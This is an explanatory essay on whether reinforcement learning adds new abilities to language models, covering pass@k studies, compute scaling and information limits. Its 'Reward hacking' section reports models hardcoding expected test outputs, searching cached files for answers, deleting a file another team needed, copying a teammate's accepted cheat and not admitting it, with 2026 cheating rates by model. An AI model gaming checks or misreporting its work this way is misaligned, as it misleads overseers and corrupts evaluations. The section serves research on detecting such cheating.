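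Patel had asked Besiroglu and Erdil about the idea that language models are already small AGIs, held back by restrictions that engineers can remove one at a time. Besiroglu replied that five years earlier, someone could have called AlphaZero a "mini AGI" that only needed some text to train on and some context, but adding these would not have worked. Erdil said many people were impressed that AlphaZero had learned its games without any human knowledge, but attempts to apply the approach to maths didn't produce competent agents. They thought a system could have many of the right ingredients and still be several difficult discoveries away from general intelligence.

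When Patel relayed this a month later, Douglas agreed that AlphaZero had a high intellectual ceiling but said it lacked "the first rung" on real-world tasks, which language models get from pre-training. A program that plays a game against itself gets a useful score even when both sides move at random, because one side wins. A program that types at random will never build a working website, so it never gets a reward to learn from.

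*Max Out GRPO Signal* uses a version of GRPO in which the strength of the signal depends on p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so the signal is strongest when half the attempts succeed. A program playing against itself stays near that point throughout training because its opponent improves at the same rate. A maths problem has no opponent, so a program that starts with p at zero gets no signal and stays there. This is a good explanation of why AlphaZero's success didn't spread. R1-Zero started well above zero and improved greatly at maths, the subject Erdil had used to show AlphaZero's limits.

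AlphaZero's tasks got harder automatically as it improved. Language models lack this, so a lab has to keep finding problems that its model can solve only some of the time. There are plenty of these in competition maths, but somebody has to build them for the work of an insurance office.

Erdil's deeper worry was that acting independently over long periods might be for language models what maths was for AlphaZero. Knowing about a task doesn't always give a model enough initial skill for reinforcement learning to build on, and he used the example of Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude could probably tell a player how to get out of Mount Moon, a cave in the game, because the internet is full of advice about it, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played.

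Patel had pointed out to Erdil and Besiroglu that both chat and reasoning took only about 1% more computing power than pre-training alone, so the next ability might need just as little. Besiroglu thought this was hindsight, because reasoning looked easy in 2025 only after trillions of tokens of training data and years of engineering, and would have looked impossible in 2015. Douglas's reply therefore refutes the claim that language models are in the same position as AlphaZero, but it can't show that they already succeed some of the time at every kind of office work. A lab can test this for a given task by letting a model try it a few hundred times before any RL and counting the successes.

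### Reward hacking

The advantage is calculated only from scores, so it doesn't reflect how the model earned them. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task that is too hard for it. Seven are honest and fail. In the eighth, the model writes the values that the tests expect straight into the code. That attempt passes, gets an advantage of +2.65, and becomes more likely next time, while the honest attempts each get −0.38. Cheating is reinforced most strongly on tasks where honest attempts rarely succeed, which are also the tasks a lab most wants its model to learn from.

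Douglas told Patel that models will even look through cached Python files to find those values. He still thought such tests were much closer to a true signal than people's preferences. Guo and colleagues agree, and they avoided trained reward models for their reasoning tasks because those were too easy to exploit in large-scale RL.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published figures on how often finished models cheat. The reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 20 models ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

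| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so training with RL does not inevitably lead to a high rate. Gray Swan also counts more than tricks with tests as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that runs a thousand such tasks a day would have about eight cases of cheating to find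 daily.

How often agents cheat also depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did.

Cheating can also distort the evidence for what RL has achieved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the test. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers attributed the cheating to training techniques. The models often did not admit to cheating, so asking them is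 not a reliable way to detect it. Efroni (2026) considers human inspectors and AI judges potentially unreliable too, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants loopholes in programming tasks that let a program detect when a model uses one.

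## Whether the training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

RL could bring a model to expert level by teaching it to do something it could not do before, or by making it do every time what it used to do once in twenty attempts. Patel raised the second possibility with Douglas and Bricken in May 2025, citing a Tsinghua University paper in which base models given enough tries could answer questions as well as reasoning models. He asked whether RL was drawing out new capabilities or just "putting the blinders on them".

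### Pass@k

The paper relies on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right on 5% of tries will succeed at least once in 64 tries about 96% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). A model can therefore have a high pass@64 even if its single answers are usually wrong.

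Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on a single try, and RL turns it into a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. On a single try, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 5%. More tries don't raise the trained model's score, but the base model's score passes it at the 18th try and reaches 96% by the 64th. Most of the debate is about whether real models behave like these two.

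### The Tsinghua experiments

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL. For maths, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six problem sets, ranging from school exercises to the AIME. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most sets and up to 1,024 on the AIME. They also tested programming and questions about images.

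The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the maths sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Two stronger RL-trained models began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the AIME but eventually fell behind.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself, using GRPO on competition maths, and measured it along the way:

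| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 try | Practised problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL doesn't always lower the score at 256 tries. When the team compared six RL algorithms, the model trained with Reinforce++ scored about half a point above the base model on all three sets of problems. The results are stronger evidence that RL added very little when the model had many tries than that it always lowers the score.

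With so many tries, a model could get the right answer by guessing. A program that picked 1,024 random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would hit the answer to a given AIME problem about 64% of the time. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the six hardest AIME problems that the base model solved and the team could judge clearly, five had at least one sound solution. The same pattern appeared on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck.

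The two models also solved mostly the same problems. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a published subset of the programming results, the RL-trained model solved 20 problems, only one of which the base model had missed.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's written solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 outscored its base model however many attempts both were given. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, whereas the RL methods of the time only made existing ones easier to find.

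### Douglas's and Bricken's replies

Douglas told Patel he was "pretty sure" the paper had used Llama and Qwen models, which are much smaller than the model behind R1-Zero. He didn't know how much computing power had gone into the RL, but doubted that it came close to the amount used for pre-training. He considered computing power a decent proxy for how much new knowledge or capability training adds, so in his view a small amount of RL should add little. He also pointed out that DeepMind's Go and chess programs had used the reward signal alone to learn things no person knew. He saw "nothing structurally limiting about the algorithm" that would stop language models from doing the same.

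Yue and colleagues argue that a language model has vastly more options to search than a Go program, and that the pre-training that makes its first successes possible also limits what it explores. Most of its attempts resemble what the base model already writes, and those that differ greatly are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Douglas's examples show that RL can discover new knowledge when a program is free to explore, but exploring is harder for a program that writes text. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

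Bricken thought Douglas's caveats were the most important, but he also questioned whether the finding was much of a criticism. A monkey at a typewriter will eventually produce Shakespeare, he said, and real tasks offer so many possible actions that people need training to get a model to "zero in on doing the reasonable things."

His argument is strong for office work. A firm can use a model that is right once in twenty tries only if something can pick out the right answer, as unit tests do for code, and nobody has an equivalent test for a letter to an unhappy client. Over many steps, greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. A model that is 90% reliable per step will finish a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that is 99% reliable will finish it 37% of the time. The more reliable model has learned no new kind of step, but it can do a job that the other would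 almost certainly fail to complete in 1,000 attempts.

This reply doesn't address problems that a model could solve before RL but not afterwards. It also holds only if the base model can already do each step some of the time.

### Longer training

Douglas's point about computing power suggests experimenting with longer training, as NVIDIA did in 2025 in a project called ProRL. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL as showing that prolonged RL can expand what a model is able to reason about.

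A related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 tasks, including maths, code, science and logic puzzles, for around 16,000 GPU-hours. Its single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in maths and 54.8 points on the puzzles. These are large gains, but single-attempt scores can't show whether the original model would have found the same answers with more tries. The model had also learned from R1's solutions before this training, so some of its later reasoning may have come from R1.

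ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* continued the training from that point in two ways. With the usual 16 attempts per problem, the maths score rose only from 61.69 to 62.02 after another 134 hours. With 512 attempts per problem, it reached 62.85 after 123 hours and 63.03 after 174. Liu and colleagues argue that the plateau came from too little exploration, not from a fundamental limit of RL. The result supports them only weakly, because with equal computing power the average advantage of the larger groups was a third of a percentage point. Both projects were also tiny compared with the pre-training of a leading model, so neither could test Douglas's argument at the scale he had in mind.

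### The same test on agents

Maths and code may be unusual, because pre-training includes so much of both. It includes far fewer examples of tasks that require a model to use tools over several turns, which are closer to office work. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three sets of such tasks, with up to 128 attempts each. The base models used a light harness, meaning software that supplies simple instructions and accepts loosely formatted tool calls.

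One of the sets, WebShop, asks a model to shop in a simulated online store. These are the results for Google's Gemma-4-31B:

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved some of the time | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

This is close to the imaginary pair of models above. A shop would prefer the post-trained model, since there was no task the base model could do every time. But the post-trained model now failed every time on many tasks that the base model sometimes managed.

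The larger the model, the fewer attempts the base version needed to overtake the trained one. On WebShop, it needed about three attempts for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma and more than 128 for the 4-billion-parameter one. If the Tsinghua result came only from using small models, larger models should have needed more attempts. Douglas's point about the amount of RL could still hold, because the companies haven't fully disclosed how they trained these models.

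The comparison also covers everything done after pre-training, including fine-tuning on examples, so RL may not be responsible for the whole difference. Oh and colleagues turned off the post-trained models' thinking mode for the main comparison, which may have disabled some of what RL had taught them. The team also used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Ordinary PPO raised the single-attempt score from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%. Making the model's attempts more varied on problems it kept failing brought the single-attempt score to 61.1% and pass@128 to 69.7%, so much of the loss in pass@128 was avoidable, though it still ended below where it began.

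### What an average can hide

Pass@k can fall even when a model has gained new abilities, because it combines gains on problems the model has learned to solve with losses on problems it has stopped solving. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training tends to lower pass@k. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of answers the model tries.

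One team trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average single-attempt score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. When the team updated the model only on problems where all the sampled attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence that RL can teach a model to solve new problems, and that most of the updates in the usual method do something else.

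Researchers also disagree about what a given pass@k result means. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school maths. Its single-attempt score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The second rise is a small expansion by the Tsinghua team's test, but Bangera and Gupta take it as proof that the knowledge was already there. Their better evidence is that simple classifiers reading the model's internal states could detect planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at every stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the more familiar crossover in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the RL-trained version ahead at up to 16 tries and the base model ahead at 64. It concludes that RL "does not expand" what a model can do, but an experiment that cost about three dollars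 is weak support for such a broad claim.

### Building new procedures from familiar steps

Nobody can be sure which methods an ordinary language model picked up in pre-training. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language with known rules. (Patel is a University College London researcher, not the podcast host.) One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". In pre-training, the model saw only single steps like these. RL then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct final letter within 256 tokens.

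The harder problems were too long to solve one step at a time within that limit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine steps. For example, it could turn "bae" directly into "a", a move absent from its pre-training. It improved at single steps first, and combined steps overtook them only after about 12,500 rounds of training.

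Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, which had to simplify logical circuits. They first taught it the single steps with worked examples. After RL, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve with single steps, given 16 attempts at each. The model they started from rarely solved any of these problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. In seven of nine cases, the RL-trained model also correctly used a shortcut that no training problem had required.

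These experiments refute the general claim that RL can only raise the probability of complete solutions the base model already produces. They don't show how often RL does more than this in ordinary training. The token limit created much of the difficulty, since with more tokens the base model might have solved some of the problems step by step. The results also depended on the pre-training data. RL did not reliably find the shortcuts when the model had seen the steps mostly in isolation instead of in sequences.

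*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues the opposite on theoretical grounds, claiming that without exploration from outside, RLVR mainly changes the probabilities of attempts the model can already produce. But a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so "can already produce" means little without a limit on the number of attempts. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) sets a practical limit and asks whether a base model ever produces a complete solution within it, and whether the model can carry out each part of the solution separately.

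If the model knows the parts of a solution and sometimes puts them together, RL should make its solutions more reliable. If it knows the parts but never combines them, RL may get no reward to learn from. RL sometimes failed for this reason in Qu's tests on three small models, and a modest number of examples of combined steps was enough for it to start working. If the model doesn't know the parts, someone has to teach it those first.

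Other recent results fit this account. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then alternated RL with small amounts of teaching, in which a model studied worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond its limit. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models'.

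The effect of RL also depends on the training that comes before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a partly pre-trained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model studied correct solutions to the same questions before RL, RL only made it more consistent. The paper suggests that studying the solutions left the model with less to discover through RL. However, 32 attempts is a much easier test than the hundreds used in other studies.

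Good feedback may therefore be enough for the office tasks in Douglas's forecast that combine familiar skills. It probably won't be enough for jobs that depend on something pre-training never covered, such as a firm's private software, unless the lab also supplies examples.

### Dubois's answer in 2026

When Turck asked Dubois whether RL creates new capabilities or makes better use of existing ones, he called it a difficult question to answer scientifically. According to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, he said one could argue that a model trained on the entire internet already has every capability latent in it. But he thought models had clearly developed "new functional capabilities" as companies scaled up RL, such as checking their answers and thinking longer to improve them. For a sense of scale, he compared the 50,000 examples used to fine-tune Alpaca, an early model he had worked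 on at Stanford, with the roughly one million data points that DeepSeek and Kimi seem to use for RL.

Dubois's examples don't settle whether RL adds abilities, because Yue and colleagues found that some base models sometimes rechecked their work on hard AIME problems. Dubois ended by saying that RL had "unlocked" more advanced capabilities. That fairly describes a skill that a model once showed too rarely to be useful, but it leaves open how much of the skill the model had before RL.

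### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. Nobody had written these solutions down, so the models can't have memorised them in pre-training. The results rule out the crudest sceptical view, that a trained model can only repeat what people already know. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the Tsinghua result sets a low limit on what such systems can achieve.

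Successful proofs are much weaker evidence about RL itself. Most of the improvement might have come from a stronger base model or from a longer search for each proof. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, Dubois says he knows many mathematicians who use GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of OpenAI's model that thinks for longer, because they can leave it running for an hour or two. A successful proof may therefore depend heavily on the computing power used to search for it.

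To isolate the effect of RL, a lab would have to give the base model, the version from before RL, the same problems, tools and amount of computing power. Mathematics is well suited to this test because a proof checker can pick out one correct proof from thousands of failed attempts. If the base model found most of the same proofs, RL would have saved a lot of computing power without extending what the system could prove. If it found almost none, Douglas would have much better evidence that RL adds abilities than the analogy with Go provides.

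## How far reinforcement learning compute can be scaled

Douglas answered the Tsinghua paper by arguing that the labs had used too little computing power, or compute, on RL to show what the method could do. His forecast therefore depends on how much more compute they can devote to RL and how much that will improve the models.

### The headroom in early 2025

In May 2025, Patel asked Douglas why a lab that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a base model would spend only about a million on RL. He was recalling an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but got the numbers slightly wrong. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei wrote that every company was spending little on RL, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was "enough to get huge gains". He didn't say what Anthropic spent. He used "hundreds of millions" for the amount companies were working to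 spend on RL, and put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions. The gap was probably smaller than Patel suggested, but RL spending still had plenty of room to grow.

The claim that o3 took ten times as much compute as o1 comes from a chart in OpenAI's o3 livestream, and the presenters didn't explain what its axis measured. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, the research institute Epoch AI concludes that the axis almost certainly shows only RL compute. The weakest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on the AIME, which would be unlikely if the axis showed total training compute.

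DeepSeek is again the best source for absolute amounts. Epoch AI estimated that the RL for R1 took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, or $1 million, roughly 20% of the amount used to train its base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's own paper as reporting that the RL for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of pre-training.

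The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ operations. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, as it apparently had between o1 and o3, it would grow from R1's level to that scale in about nine months. The labs had a lot of room to scale RL, but at that rate they could use it up within a year.

### Why the labs waited

Douglas explained the delay by comparing it to space travel, where a ship that leaves later with better engines can arrive first. Similarly, a lab wants to be sure of its algorithm before it pays for a very large run. He added that mistakes do less damage in RL than in pre-training, because a lab can add abilities to a finished base model in stages, whereas a mistake halfway through pre-training can ruin the run. OpenAI could therefore release o1 at one level of compute and spend the next few months increasing it.

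Judging by GPT-5, prudence wasn't the only reason. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a lab cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a lab could match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. According to Epoch, OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model but didn't have time to scale it further. Larger runs would have required more experiments and more high-quality training data, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

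McGrew expected progress in reasoning to slow because, as he told Sequoia Capital, a new technique often starts with an "overhang" of compute, data and algorithmic improvements that researchers eventually use up. He thought pre-training had already reached diminishing returns. A model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in intelligence takes several times as much compute as the one before.

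### Measured scaling curves

In pre-training, researchers can predict fairly well how much a larger run will improve a model. Khatri and colleagues tried to make RL equally predictable by fitting this curve to their training runs:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

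For the team's best recipe, B was about 2. With that value, a run gets half of the possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, and 99% at ten times. After that, spending any further compute on the same training and the same problems achieves practically nothing.

The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems and tested it on 1,000 held-back problems. It compared many variants of the algorithm in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the long run closely predicted the second half.

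ScaleRL's ceiling was 0.61, plus or minus about 0.02, which was higher than those of several published recipes, including DeepSeek's version of GRPO. Many popular refinements mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling, but some choices changed the ceiling itself. In one early recipe, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, although both slowed progress at first.

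These results support Douglas's case for waiting. Some methods that looked better in small runs fell behind in larger ones, so a lab that committed early could have spent heavily on the wrong one. But the results also count against the idea that more RL compute alone will be enough. An 8-billion-parameter model with a ceiling of 0.61 would still fail 39% of its attempts on that kind of problem after unlimited training. A larger model overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. Scaling RL therefore eventually requires larger base models too, and McGrew had said that big steps in pre-training have to wait for new data centres.

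Khatri and colleagues worked mainly on maths, with some code, and measured success on problems like those in the training set. They left multi-turn tasks and work by agents for later research. Their curves therefore can't be used to estimate the limit of performance on office work.

### What ten times more compute buys

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), used the few charts OpenAI has published to compare the returns from more RL with those from letting a model think for longer. On the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL. This estimate fits the o3 chart, where the score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold.

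Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, also estimated that matching a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. OpenAI had increased pre-training compute about a hundredfold for that jump. For a model like xAI's Grok 4, which already used 200,000 GPUs, he calculated that a millionfold increase would mean replacing every GPU with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

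RL was nevertheless a bargain at first, because it started from almost nothing. Suppose a lab begins with RL at 1% of its pre-training compute and keeps multiplying it by ten:

| RL compute, as a share of pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Growth in the total since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
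| 10,000% | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated that each row improves the model about as much as letting it produce three times as many tokens. The first tenfold increase adds 9% to the training bill, while the third multiplies it by more than five. He thought another tenfold or hundredfold increase after GPT-5 might bring one or two more jumps in reasoning, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

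Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful. But it questions the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts contain few points, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little. Better algorithms can also steepen the curve. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

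Epoch AI also doubts that long reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million tokens, at around a third of the cost. According to The Transcript Desk's transcript, Dubois said in 2026 that GPT-5.5 ran about twice as fast on most tasks.

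Epoch AI is right that Ord's conversion rate between RL compute and thinking time is unreliable, but the table doesn't depend on it. However much a tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model, it requires a large increase in total training compute once RL uses as much compute as pre-training.

### When RL caught up with pre-training

In its article on reasoning models, Epoch AI expected RL compute to reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026 if it kept growing tenfold every three to five months. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, about fourfold a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI again thought RL compute couldn't keep growing at this pace for much more than a year. xAI may have reached that scale first. A chart at its Grok 4 launch in July 2025 showed about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. In November 2025, Ord believed that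 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind.

Company disclosures from 2026 give only indirect evidence of how far RL compute can be scaled. Dubois said that OpenAI had applied the RL tools it built for maths and coding contests to real-world work, which suggests that it spread its RL over more kinds of task as well as using more of it. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported their spending on computing for research when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January. Epoch AI used those documents in *R&D vs training compute* (2026) to estimate that final training runs took only a minority of that spending. Similarly, Khatri and colleagues' study used more than four times as much compute in total as its longest run did. A lab that wants to scale up its RL compute tenfold therefore has to pay for many trial runs as well.

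If Epoch AI's dates are roughly right, the tenfold jumps in compute every few months had ended, or nearly ended, by the end of 2026. Progress could have continued without them. Epoch AI had said that better data and algorithms might explain most of the gains in reasoning, and the mathematical results of 2026 came around or after the time it expected the jumps to end.

### Information per episode

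Ord had offered an explanation for RL's poor returns a month earlier, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). If an episode runs for 100,000 tokens and ends in a pass or a fail, the score carries at most one bit of information, or 1/100,000 of a bit per token. Ord estimates that pre-training offers about 3 bits per token for most of the training run, since a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next. Pre-training therefore offers at least 300,000 times as much information per token.

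A score carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. Patel gives the general formula in *Bits per sample*, where p is the chance of success:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

He compares this with pre-training, where being shown the right answer provides −log₂ p bits of information if the answer is a single token.

| Chance of success | Most a pass-or-fail score can carry | Shown the right answer |
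|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |

Weaker models learn more from seeing the answer, and less from a score, than stronger models do. Longer tasks make learning from scores even less efficient. Ord guesses that training on the hardest software tasks o3 could manage would take a million tokens per episode. He also quotes Steve Newman's observation that a model training on month-long projects would receive one bit of information a month.

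The bound limits how much a model can learn from its scores, but it doesn't show how much that learning improves its performance. With 512 attempts in each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero received about 5.3 million right-or-wrong scores, which carried at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 0.7 megabytes. Yet training on them raised its AIME score about fivefold.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a July 2026 blog post, suggests that RL works with so little information because every bit of a pass-or-fail score concerns success, while most of the information in pre-training concerns exactly which word comes next, which hardly matters for completing a task. The post reports that training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token works less well than RL, even though it gives the model far more information than the scores do. The post describes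 its theory as speculative, but some explanation of this kind has to be right, because RL plainly does more than you would expect from a simple count of bits.

On this theory, RL can move a model a short distance in a very precise direction. That would explain why RL works on language models but needed enormous amounts of play to teach a program simple video games from scratch. It would also explain why labs now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns from examples of the behaviour that RL will later refine. Patel agrees that the information a model gets from RL is unusually valuable, because it directly concerns economically useful work, but he stresses that the model must already succeed fairly often to get it.

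A lab can also get more than one bit of information from an episode by giving partial credit. Ord acknowledges this but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

His best guess is that the shortage of information will limit how broadly models improve but won't stop them from becoming very good at the tasks they are trained on. In pre-training, a model learns about fashion, Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter fan fiction without the lab choosing those subjects, and the early GPT models turned out to have abilities that OpenAI hadn't known about. RL improves the skills the lab chose to train. When DeepMind trained programs on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another.

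If Ord is right, the problem is bigger for Douglas's hope of general ability than for his fallback of automating work task by task, which already assumes that a lab will train each skill deliberately. For RL to make models general, the lab would have to train on a wide variety of tasks and spend compute on long episodes for each one.

### The limit around 2030

Patel also presented Douglas with an objection from Erdil and Besiroglu, who thought AI was further than Douglas believed from working coherently for long periods and handling images and other media well. They argued that advances such as reasoning had come with compute increases of many orders of magnitude, and that such growth can't continue much beyond 2030 because chips, electricity and eventually the size of the world economy will limit it. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, in their view, the chance of it arriving in any given year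 falls considerably.

Douglas agreed with most of this. He called the distribution of likely dates "bimodal" and mentioned that one of his conversations had become the section "this decade or bust" in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He said labs could increase their training compute dramatically over the next few years, and RL compute most of all.

The date matters because growth compounds. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it will increase a thousandfold in about five years. If growth then slows to 1.5 times a year, the next thousandfold increase will take about 17 years. Douglas and his critics largely agree about how compute will grow but disagree about whether the first thousandfold increase will be enough. Douglas did not estimate how much compute a drop-in worker would require. Ord estimates that a thousand times more RL compute improves performance about as much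 as letting a model think for 30 times longer, which would be a large gain on a maths test but might not make up for a missing ability.

The leading labs could postpone the limit for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded labs together probably used less than half. Even if OpenAI used every AI chip, its compute would grow only seven- to tenfold, which is less than two years' growth at the fourfold rate.

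Douglas's five-year forecast ends in May 2030, around when this growth is expected to slow. If the drop-in worker hasn't appeared by then, the odds for each later year would be much lower by his own reasoning, so he couldn't just extend the forecast by a year or two.

### The shortage of chips to run the models

Patel asked whether the world would have enough chips to run AI workers (inference) once a lab had trained one. He put the world's stock at the equivalent of 10 million H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, and used a figure of 100 million for 2028 from the published scenario *AI 2027*. By some estimates, an H100 performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. If each AI worker needed one chip, there would be 100 million of them in 2028, and growth might then slow because chip factories would be at capacity.

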